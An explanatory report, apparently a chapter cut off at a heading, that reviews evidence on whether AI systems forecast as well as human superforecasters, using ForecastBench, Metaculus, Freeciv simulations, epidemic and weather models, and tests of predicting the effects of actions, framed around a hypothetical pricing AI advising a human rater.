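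## Do more capable AIs forecast better than people?

In 2024 the best human forecasters clearly outperformed the AIs tested against them. By autumn 2026 the best AI systems matched the best human forecasters on the two main public tests, ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments, and were well ahead of ordinary people.

### How ForecastBench compares them

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. The questions are about the future, so no model can have memorised the answers. Half are *dataset questions*, which a program writes from templates and public statistics. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in a 30-day period than its recent average. The other half are *market questions*, which come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket. One asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.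 The institute scores each half separately and averages the two scores.

Dataset questions suit a forecaster who can look up a long series of figures and calculate how often it rises. Market questions more often concern one-off events, so they test judgement better. The pricing rule has features of both, because the marketplace has records of earlier commission increases but has never tried this one.

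Superforecasters took part only once, in July 2024, and newer models have answered different questions. The institute therefore adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the question. For market questions, it subtracts the squared error of the market price. A forecaster who scores 0.10 where the market scored 0.12 then ranks above one who scores 0.08 where the market scored 0.05. For dataset questions, the institute uses a statistical model to estimate difficulty from other forecasters' results.

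*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Lower scores are better. GPT-4, released almost two years before GPT-4.5, scored 0.131. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and at that rate they would match superforecasters in November 2026.

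GPT-4.5's result was due in large part to copying market prices. The prompt for each market question included a recent price, and the model's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994. On a version of the test without prices, models were improving at market questions by 0.036 a year.

Outside teams then entered systems built for forecasting. The company xAI let a preview of its Grok 4.20 model search the web and averaged eight of its forecasts. Another company, Cassi AI, built a system that splits a question into smaller ones, searches for news, combines forecasts from several models and rechecks the result if it is far from the market price. In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that both systems were 0.017 behind the superforecasters, or about a year of progress.

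By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's new system came closest: if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. The figure was 14% to 16% for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, and 17 entries ranked above them on an early leaderboard for dataset questions.

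ForecastBench now reports a *Brier Index*, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Always answering 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. In October 2026, Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gave the superforecasters' index as 68.9 and the best AI's as 68.8. Converting these back into approximate Brier scores gives the last row of this table:

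| Date | Superforecasters | Best AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 0.081 | 0.101 | 0.020 |
| March 2026 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.017 |
| October 2026 | 0.097 | 0.097 | less than 0.001 |

The superforecasters' score gets worse further down the table, even though they made all their forecasts in 2024. The scale shifts as new questions are added, so scores can be compared only on the same date. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that harder questions alone lowered the superforecasters' published index for market questions by 4.7 points between April and August 2026.

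### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

The forecasting platform Metaculus has people and AIs answer the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026, it compared a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, with a team of the ten bots (AI systems) that had done best on a separate set of questions. Both teams forecast 99 events, and each team's forecast was usually the median of its members' forecasts. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, but the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

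Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* defines the bots' head-to-head score as 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what actually happened. For example, the bots score about −10.5 if they gave 0.63 and the professionals gave 0.70. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
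|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The last interval is an estimate from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports for the summer. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. This does not show that the teams are equally good, since the bots could be several points better or worse.

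The bots showed no clear improvement over the first four seasons, then closed most of the gap with the professionals before the next comparison. In the spring, the professionals won on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

The best individual forecasters are still people. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four of the ten did in the summer. Luck strongly affects rankings of so many individuals, and the professionals could learn from one another's forecasts while each bot worked alone. Still, the drop from nine to four is consistent with the team results.

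Metaculus also has evidence that more capable AIs forecast better. In the spring it ran 65 bots with the same prompt but different models or ways of searching for news. For eight models, it compared a standard version with one that reasoned longer, and the one that reasoned longer won every time. If extra reasoning made no difference, this would happen about once in 256 tries. However, newer models didn't always win. GPT-5.1 finished ahead of GPT-5.2, though by too little to rule out luck.

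The software around a model also affects how well it forecasts. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, Metaculus entered a bot that used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a simple prompt. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, it came 33rd against 1,130 people but was in the bottom half of those who answered most of the questions. A specialised system from the company Preseen came third, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In August, AIs held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, compares these tournaments to exhibition matches but thinks AIs are now close to the best human forecasters. A year earlier, he thought they couldn't compete.

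### Disputes over the human baseline

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, rejects the claim of parity on ForecastBench. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares AIs that keep improving with people's forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally discuss questions in teams, which makes them more accurate.

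The human score on ForecastBench is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters. This also favours the people, because a crowd's median is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post pointed out. The best AIs have therefore matched something better than a typical superforecaster but probably worse than a good team of them.

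Metaculus's tests avoid the problem of the old baseline, and its professionals could work as a team. In July, Good Judgment cited the large margin by which those professionals had beaten the bots in every season. The spring results, which Metaculus published in September, make that argument much weaker. Two tests with different flaws have now produced nearly the same result, which is better evidence for parity than either would be alone.

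The Forecasting Research Institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. In mid-October, Harford reported that the institute was still gathering human forecasts, and it had not published any results by early December. Until it publishes them, the comparison on ForecastBench depends on a statistical adjustment that the institute says becomes less reliable each month.

Dominus checked for one possible flaw in the adjustment. Forecasters tend to do better relative to the market on questions that are hard for the market, so an unusual mix of questions could have made the superforecasters look better than they are. Correcting for this improved their score by just 0.0006. But only 57 of their market questions have resolved, so luck could have had a large effect on their score.

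### Looking things up and copying prices

Good Judgment also complains that many of the questions reward looking up data. Even some market questions do, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Performance on such questions is weak evidence of how an AI would handle a new kind of crisis.

An AI that forecasts better because it can look up more still has a foresight advantage, as does the pricing AI that has read every supplier's messages when its rater has read only a few dozen. De Neufville thinks people often use judgement in place of analysis that would take them too long. An AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

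Copying the market price is a more serious problem. Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price on the day their forecasts were due. After allowing for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. The test is demanding because the price given in the prompts was ten days older and slightly less accurate than the one used for comparison. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Each would pass a significance test without the allowance for multiple tests, which Dominus considers fair for these two because others had singled them out beforehand.

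The superforecasters saw the prices too, and they beat the market by 0.017 on average, while Cassi's system beat it by 0.022, so this doesn't put people ahead of AIs. But it suggests that most AIs add little or nothing to what traders already know. ForecastBench's own simple models had a median Brier Index of 68.1 on market questions when they saw the price and 51.5 when they didn't, which is barely better than always answering 50%. These models couldn't search for news, so the result probably understates what an AI with better tools could do. Even so, nobody trades contracts on whether a marketplace's suppliers will leave, so a pricing AI would have no market forecast to start from.

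Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on forecasting the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The AI did as well as the market but, according to its explanation for one forecast, had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says superforecasters beat the market. For example, they gave a cut in September 2025 a 100% chance, while the market gave it a little over 90%. That one correct forecast improves on the market's Brier score by less than 0.01, so many such decisions would be needed to establish an advantage.

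### Crossing or convergence

Parity between AIs and the best human forecasters could have two explanations. AIs may be on course to become much more accurate than people, in which case their advantage will keep growing. Or both may already be close to the limit of how accurately events can be predicted, in which case neither can get far ahead.

AIs' progress on ForecastBench didn't slow noticeably as they approached the superforecasters' level, as it should have if that level were a ceiling. In March 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues extended the trend and expected AIs to match superforecasters in May 2027, but AIs did so about ten months earlier. Part of the improvement may have come from better search and from combining models, and such gains could run out.

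The dataset questions are better evidence that AIs have overtaken superforecasters. If the 17 entries that rank above the superforecasters stay there as more questions resolve, the superforecasters' forecasts on these questions can't have been as accurate as possible. This would fit de Neufville's view that people lack the time to do all the useful analysis.

Results on market questions are harder to interpret, because half of the questions have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. If an event is priced at 3% and that price is about right, nobody can do much better than the market. Equal scores on such questions are nearly inevitable, so they are little evidence of how an AI and a person would compare on a question with a very uncertain outcome.

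Forecasters can beat market prices on some questions, though. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 races on the day before the election. Superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101 (lower is better), assuming the Democrat would win in Alaska, where counting continued. If the Republican won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. The races weren't independent, so they provide less evidence than 16 independent races would. The superforecasters were more confident than the market about Democrats in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and one correct judgement about the national mood could account for all three.

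A more direct way to look for a ceiling is to ask whether equally accurate forecasters agree. If an AI and a person both state the best obtainable probability, they must give the same number. Suppose instead that they have the same average Brier score but often give different numbers. Both must then be short of the ceiling, and averaging their forecasts would do better than either. For forecasts a and r, the average forecast's Brier score is

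(AI's score + person's score)/2 − (a − r)²/4.

If the AI says 0.6 and the person says 0.8, averaging gains 0.01.

The spread of scores in spring 2026 implies that the teams on Metaculus disagreed, with one typically giving the actual outcome about a fifth more probability than the other, such as 0.72 against 0.60. Since they disagreed but scored about the same, neither can have reached the best achievable score. But averaging 0.72 and 0.60 improves the score by less than 0.004, so the disagreement proves only that there was a little room for improvement.

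Forecasts could have much more room to improve where people and AIs make the same mistakes. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI solved one within months. A single surprise proves little, and some experts deny that there is a problem. But if forecasters keep underestimating progress, they could do better just by raising their estimates, even if they closely agree with one another.

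The clearest sign that AIs had overtaken the best human forecasters would be a lead on the same questions that then grew. If scores on Metaculus vary as much as they did in spring 2026, a test would need about 650 questions, more than six seasons' worth, for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of two points. A lead of ten points would probably be obvious within one season. If AIs were instead converging with professionals, their lead would stay near zero even as they got better at other tasks, their forecasts would come to match the professionals' question by question, and averaging the two would stop improving accuracy.

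For now, AIs seem more likely to overtake people on questions where a lot of research helps. It is still unclear whether they will also do so on one-off political events. De Neufville notes that some of the AIs' faults, such as failing to read certain web pages, look easy to fix, which is a reason to expect further progress.

### What parity means for raters

These results don't yet refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. The bots haven't beaten Metaculus's professionals, who are trained people working as a team. But the professionals led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, and a year later their lead was too small to distinguish from luck. The prediction could still hold if the bots stop improving near the professionals' level, but there is little evidence that they will.

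Most raters are neither superforecasters nor professionals. Harford gives the general public a Brier Index of 62.8 and the best AI 68.8. These correspond to Brier scores of about 0.138 and 0.097, so the AI has a foresight advantage of roughly 0.04. A perfect forecaster has the same advantage over someone who says 50% when the true probability is 70%. Even if AIs never become more accurate than superforecasters, they will keep this advantage over ordinary people who forecast without help.

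The gap is probably larger for a rater working alone, because ForecastBench's figure for the public also comes from the median forecast of a crowd. A rater who knows the business well might forecast it better than the public forecasts world events, but neither test measures that.

AIs without special tools have no such lead. Harford gives ordinary language models a score of just over 61, slightly below the public's. A pricing AI that had to rely on what it learned in training might therefore predict no better than its rater. One that could search the news, read the suppliers' messages and combine several forecasts would be much more like the systems that have matched superforecasters.

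## Does the advantage hold at longer horizons?

The AI systems that match the best human forecasters are too new for anyone to have scored their two-year forecasts, and two years is the horizon that matters for the pricing rule. Researchers have instead looked for evidence in a computer game where a long future plays out in minutes, in historical records, and in weather forecasting, where two weeks is a long horizon.

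Most of these studies compare stronger AIs with weaker ones rather than with people. They are still relevant to the foresight advantage, because it grows or shrinks with the AI's accuracy when the rater works without help.

### Forecasting a simulated world

A yes-or-no question about a quantity needs a threshold, such as "Will more than 100 suppliers leave?" CRPS, short for continuous ranked probability score, covers every threshold at once. The forecaster gives a whole distribution, where F(z) is the probability that the outcome is at most z. If the outcome turns out to be y, the score is

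CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz,

where 1[z ≥ y] equals 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. For each z, the squared term is the Brier score on the question "Will the outcome be at most z?" The result is in the same units as the quantity, and lower is better. A forecaster who is certain that 100 suppliers will leave scores 30 if 130 do.

Lee and colleagues use CRPS in ForecastBench-Sim. They let computer-controlled civilizations compete in Freeciv, an open-source strategy game, and freeze the game at turn 60. The forecaster gets a report of tables and maps and answers questions about seven later dates, from turn 90 to turn 270. For example, the forecaster predicts how many cities a civilization called Komi, which has 19, will have at turn 240. It answers with five numbers, and gives the outcome a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% chance, respectively, of falling below them.

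Lee and colleagues divide each CRPS by a fixed range, such as 40 for cities, so that they can average across different quantities. The average for nine AI models rose from 0.134 at 30 turns ahead to 0.639 at 210. The models answered questions about the report they were given almost perfectly, so they weren't just misreading it.

These long-range forecasts are poor. Someone who spread their probability evenly over the fixed range would score at most 0.33 whenever the outcome fell inside it. On yes-or-no questions, the models' average Brier score rose from 0.205 to 0.264 as the horizon lengthened, with a peak of 0.287 at 150 turns ahead. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, which is better than the models did on the most distant questions. Ten people tried 24 of the quantity questions in a pilot, which is too few to say how much better or worse people are.

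### Stronger models, worse long-range forecasts

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked whether stronger models are better at forecasting over longer horizons. They ranked models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6 by a capability index, a single number summarising results on many general benchmarks. They then compared this ranking with the models' CRPS using a rank correlation, where +1 would mean that a stronger model always forecast better and −1 that it always forecast worse.

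| What the models forecast | Horizon | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Freeciv | 30 turns | +0.67 |
| Freeciv | 210 turns | −0.42 |
| US measles cases, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| US measles cases, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 |
| Simulated epidemics | up to 210 days | −0.62 |
| Simulated steady growth, then a drop | up to 210 days | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 |
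| House prices in 19 US cities | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |

In Freeciv, the reversal at 210 turns appeared only for quantities that often fall. A civilization's treasury dropped by more than 40% from its peak in 91% of the games, and the correlation for treasuries was −0.46. Territory, population and number of cities also had negative correlations. The number of known technologies can't fall, and its correlation was +0.22. Only the treasury result was statistically significant by itself.

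To look for the cause of the reversal, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health measure cut transmission. They showed the models the first 60 days of growth and asked for forecasts up to 210 days ahead. For comparison, they generated series that grew by a steady amount and then dropped in the same way. Stronger models did worse on the epidemics and better on the steady series. (An appendix describes the second result as no correlation, but it isn't negative either way.) The reversal therefore requires the series to grow faster and faster before it drops.

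House prices, hyperinflation and COVID-19 are weaker evidence than they look, because Merrill and colleagues picked them knowing that the trend had broken. Forecasters who expected it to continue were bound to do badly. The measles records don't have this problem, since they cover 1,339 outbreak seasons across the United States before there was a vaccine, including mild ones. The reversal still appeared. Influenza, which grows less explosively, showed no reversal.

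The measles result isn't very secure, though. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation at 20 weeks runs from −0.69 to −0.03. At 16 weeks, much of the pattern depends on three Mistral models of modest capability that forecast unusually well. Without them, the correlation weakens from −0.40 to −0.20, which could be due to chance. On the other hand, many of the models are closely related, and when Merrill and colleagues kept only the strongest model from each release, the correlations became more negative, at −0.68 for Freeciv and −0.53 for measles.

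Strong models from different companies differ from weak ones in how companies train them, as well as in capability, so ranking them can't establish that capability itself makes forecasts worse. Merrill and colleagues therefore compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, each before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. On 100 new simulated epidemics, both the larger size and the extra training made the 210-day forecasts worse. The extra training multiplied the error at least tenfold in 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one.

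### Why yes-or-no questions hide the problem

The stronger models detected exponential growth and extrapolated it further. Their upper estimates rose with the trend, while their lower estimates barely moved. If the growth then stopped, the upper estimates were far too high.

Suppose complaints from the marketplace's suppliers have been doubling every week. Two AIs give a 90% chance that complaints will settle at 100 a week. The weaker AI puts the remaining 10% on 1,000 a week. The stronger one works out where the doubling would lead and puts its remaining 10% on 10,000 a week.

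| Complaints a week | Weaker AI's CRPS | Stronger AI's CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 9,729 | 8,019 |

If complaints settle at 100, the stronger AI's score is eleven times worse. If they reach 10,000, it scores better, but the gain makes up for its usual loss only if this happens more than 5% of the time. Both AIs assign a 10% chance to there being more than 500 complaints, so their Brier scores on that question are the same whatever happens.

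Merrill and colleagues found this kind of split in the models' actual answers. On the Freeciv quantities that often fall, stronger models had worse CRPS, with a correlation of −0.51. When the researchers converted the same forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts of whether the outcome would exceed a typical value, the correlation became +0.50. For measles at 16 weeks, stronger models had better Brier scores at all nine thresholds the researchers tried, which were spread across the real outcomes. Most of the stronger models' extra CRPS error probably comes from thresholds higher than almost any outbreak reached.

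The stronger models gave wider ranges than the weaker ones, which is evidence against calling them overconfident. They were also right to raise their upper estimates. An outcome should fall below a forecaster's 90% estimate nine times in ten, but in the measles forecasts this happened only 21% of the time, so the models' upper estimates were usually too low. Stronger models came closer to 90%. They scored worse on CRPS because a few of their estimates were far too high. At 16 weeks, the three Mistral models had average errors of around 400 cases, while several others, including OpenAI's o4-mini, had averages above 100,000.

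How much this matters to a rater depends on the decision. The rater should probably still prefer the stronger AI when judging whether complaints will pass the level at which the marketplace would drop the rule. But deciding how many staff to hire to answer complaints requires the expected number, and the stronger AI in the example predicts 1,090 a week while the weaker one predicts 190. A rater who knows only that such growth usually stops could easily make a better estimate than 1,090.

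### Would an AI in use make the same mistake?

In most of these experiments, the models weren't told what the numbers measured, but the marketplace's AI would know that it was looking at complaints. Telling the models which country's COVID-19 cases they were forecasting, and when the series began, changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, so stronger models did better again. For measles, saying that the numbers described a communicable disease changed the 20-week correlation from −0.50 to −0.08.

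Naming hyperinflation made no difference, even though the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 tries when Merrill and colleagues asked about the episodes directly. While forecasting prices in Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might end the inflation but still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

More thinking time didn't help much either. The researchers had kept the models' reasoning to a minimum for the historical series. When they let three of the stronger models reason at length about measles, the errors at 16 and 20 weeks hardly changed.

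The newest model in the study was Claude Opus 4.6, and later ones may have learned to expect growth to stop. The mistake also looks fairly easy to correct without changing the models, since a forecasting system could check each estimate against the largest outbreak on record or average several models' forecasts while ignoring outliers. The result is a reason not to assume that general capability carries over to long-range forecasts, but it doesn't establish that capability makes them worse in general.

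### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

Weather forecasting is a better-understood case, with decades of records and a theory of where prediction must fail.

In the pinball example, each thousandfold gain in precision extends the forecast by the same amount. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere is harder to predict, because errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones and then spread to the larger ones. Each further improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less. Suppose measuring features half as large extends the forecast by five days, and each further halving adds 60% as much as the one before. Even infinitely many halvings would add only 5/(1 − 0.6) = 12.5 days in total.

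Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the usual two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. More recent work with physics-based models puts the limit at 15 to 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

Vonich and Hakim challenged the limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. For 732 starting times in 2020, they compared GraphCast's forecast with the actual weather, then repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to bring the forecast closer. The adjustments were about the size of ordinary measurement errors, and they cut the error ten days ahead by 86% on average. In a subset that the researchers adjusted over a longer period, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and kept some skill for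 33.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting conditions required knowing the weather that followed. The results might still show that the atmosphere is predictable a month ahead, if the adjustments corrected real errors in the measurements. But the adjustments might instead have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

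Their follow-up makes the second explanation more likely. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting conditions. Adjusting the model separately for each day of the forecast reduced the error by 87%. With so many numbers to adjust, a model may be able to fit a month of weather even if the month was not predictable, and Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain about their earlier interpretation.

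Another reason for doubt is that an AI weather model can make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is if its errors grow too slowly. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four recent models that produce many possible forecasts at once. Errors spread from small features to large ones, as they should, but the models struggled to reproduce the rapid early growth of the smallest errors, which Lorenz's argument depends on. The test covered a single five-day period in June 2021.

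Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, think the same flaw explains why AI models forecast so well. The training data leave out small, fast features, so the models learn how those features affect large weather systems on average, without picking up the fast-growing errors that come with them. The version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward 24 hours at a time made useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the version with one-hour steps, small errors grew more like they do in physics-based models, and the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Some of that drop may come from taking 24 times as many steps, each with its own error. But the researchers saw the same trade-off in a much simpler system, where they controlled exactly what the AI learned from. An AI can therefore forecast well without imitating a system in detail.

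### An extra day of warning for hurricanes

Whatever the ultimate limit on forecasting, AI has made accurate forecasts possible further ahead. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in August, presents Google DeepMind's hurricane model. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model's three-day forecasts of a storm's path, strength and wind extent are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. At the pace of the past 20 years, that one-day gain would have taken about a decade.

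Newer AI models also beat older ones. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) compares FGN, a Google DeepMind model that uses the same method as the hurricane model, with the company's earlier GenCast. At horizons from three to five and a half days, FGN's predictions of a storm's path were about as accurate as GenCast's predictions made a day later. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compares forecasts of 41 storms' paths. FGN was the most accurate for 59% of the storms, GenCast for 34%, and a leading physics-based system for 7%. Both AI models still underestimated wind speeds.

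*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reported in September that Google DeepMind's model had predicted storms' paths more accurately that year than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. The center's human forecasters work with Google DeepMind and use its model, so they are similar to assisted raters, but the model alone was still more accurate.

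But Google DeepMind has released the hurricane model for anyone to run, so a rater can adopt its forecasts. These specialized models also show only that better AI can forecast a day further ahead when it has decades of measurements to learn from. They are much weaker evidence about whether a general-purpose model that improves at coding and mathematics will also predict further ahead.

### What people have managed over decades

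For horizons of many years, there is little to compare an AI with, because people have left few forecasts that can be checked. Luke Muehlhauser's review of past forecasts of ten years or more, *How feasible is long range forecasting*, found that forecasters were often too vague for anyone to judge whether they were right, and rarely said how confident they were. According to the version published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, even a precise forecast can become uncheckable, for instance if the government agency that collected the figures has stopped.

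*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examines forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 of the chances of certain political changes over periods of up to 25 years. The questions concerned things that change slowly and rarely, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

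Specialist knowledge can evidently improve forecasts even over decades, though not on every subject. An AI that knows more than its rater might have a similar long-range advantage. But when change is rare, there isn't much accuracy to gain. If 2% of borders change in a decade, someone who forecasts 2% for every border gets a Brier score of 0.0196, so even a perfect forecaster would score less than 0.02 better.

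### Where greater capability has helped

In Freeciv and in the measles records, the stronger models' lead disappeared as the horizon lengthened, which fits Barak and Edelman's argument. But they expect strong and weak forecasters to end up level, and here the stronger models ended up behind. Unpredictability can't explain that, because the stronger models could have done better by recognising it and predicting what usually happens.

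Hurricane forecasts improved at horizons of several days, where physics-based models were already useful but far from perfect. The AI models were also trained on thousands of past storms with known outcomes. A marketplace has no comparable record for forecasting its suppliers two years ahead. It may have raised its commission three or four times, under different conditions each time, and a more capable AI can't replace the missing cases just by reasoning better about those few. The AI may find substitutes in other marketplaces' records, if it can get them.

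For the pricing rule, the AI's advantage is therefore most likely to grow with capability over the first weeks and months, when the marketplace can check its forecasts and train it on the results. At two years, the advantage could grow or shrink with capability. If suppliers start leaving because others have left, the AI will have to forecast the kind of accelerating series on which stronger models did worst, and a rater who asks when there would be no suppliers left might catch the error.

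## Can AIs predict the effects of actions?

Most forecasting tests ask an AI to predict events it can't influence. An AI that uses its foresight to win approval for the pricing rule has to know what the rule itself would change, and a good forecaster can be bad at that. Suppose 300 suppliers will leave within two years if the commission stays the same, and 320 if it rises. An AI that forecasts 330 in both cases is at most 10% out, but it misses the 20 extra departures the rule would cause. An AI that forecasts 400 and 420 is much less accurate about the totals, but it gets the rule's effect exactly right.

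The Forecasting Research Institute has found signs of such a gap. Alexander talked to people there in November 2026 and reports that about a year earlier, the institute had tested AIs on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The AIs did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand what was being asked. The institute's experts expected AIs to get gradually better at conditional questions as models get smarter. They thought AIs were still worse at them than top superforecasters, but wouldn't guess how AIs compared with an average smart person. The report is secondhand and gives no scores, and the models tested are now old.

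An AI might build a causal forecast out of many conditional ones. To predict how raising a marketplace's commission would affect its suppliers, for example, it would forecast how many would leave with and without the increase if the marketplace were already in trouble, if it were healthy, if it were healthy but had a strong competitor, and so on. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to work through but manageable for an AI. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The resulting forecast would still be misleading if the AI left out a circumstance that affects both the commission and the suppliers.

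### The same world with and without a change

In a computer game, researchers can observe what happens both with and without a given action. *CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used Freeciv, the strategy game behind ForecastBench-Sim, to create 475 worlds in which three to ten computer-controlled civilizations compete. It tested eleven language models on 1,900 decision points from these games.

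To measure effects, they ran copies of a saved game with no change, with a real edit, and with a placebo. The eleven kinds of edit ranged from extra gold to more frequent disasters. A real edit might destroy a civilization's large cities while the placebo destroyed small ones, or raise a hidden trait such as aggression by 90 points while the placebo raised it by 3. The models read the game's history and a description of the edit, then forecast quantities such as the number of cities or military units. A model's predicted effect is the difference between its forecasts with and without the edit.

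For each kind of edit, the effect score is

1 − (sum of |predicted effect − actual effect|) / (sum of |actual effect|),

with −1 as the lowest possible value, and the final score is the average over the kinds of edit. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who always predicts no effect scores 0. If a higher commission drives out 20 extra suppliers, an AI that predicts 10 scores 0.5, and an AI that predicts 50 scores −0.5.

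All eleven models scored below zero in the main setting, where they could see every civilization, and nine scored below −0.3. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08. Chance events make the copies of a game diverge, so Li and colleagues estimate that even a forecaster who understood the edits perfectly would score only +0.39. But chance can't explain the negative scores, because predicting no change scores 0.

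| Model | General capability | Effect score | Right direction | Average change predicted for real edits | Average change predicted for placebos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 12 | −0.65 | 57% | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15 | −0.61 | 64% | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | −0.60 | 63% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Kimi K3 | 44 | −0.35 | 61% | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| GLM-5.3 | 45 | −0.25 | 57% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
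| Claude Opus 5 | 45 | −0.08 | 65% | 0.07 | 0.06 |

(General capability is an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The predicted changes are on a common scale, so that different quantities can be averaged.)

The models' forecasts changed almost as much after placebo edits as after real ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to over-reaction, but some of the change may be inconsistency, because the models forecast the edited and unedited games in separate answers, and two answers to the same question usually differ a little.

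The models were better at predicting the direction of an effect. Ten of the eleven got it right more than half the time. The exception, Nemotron 3 Ultra, gave many unreadable answers, which counted as wrong. Li and colleagues estimate that even a model with perfect understanding would be right only about 71% of the time because of chance, so Opus 5's 65% is better than it looks. But when the models got the direction right, 17% to 35% of their predictions were still more than twice the actual effect, a bigger error than predicting no effect.

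Predicting only the direction of an effect wouldn't help the marketplace's AI much. Nearly everyone can guess that a higher commission brings in more money per sale and drives away some suppliers, but whether the rule is profitable depends on how many leave.

### Capability, and a manual

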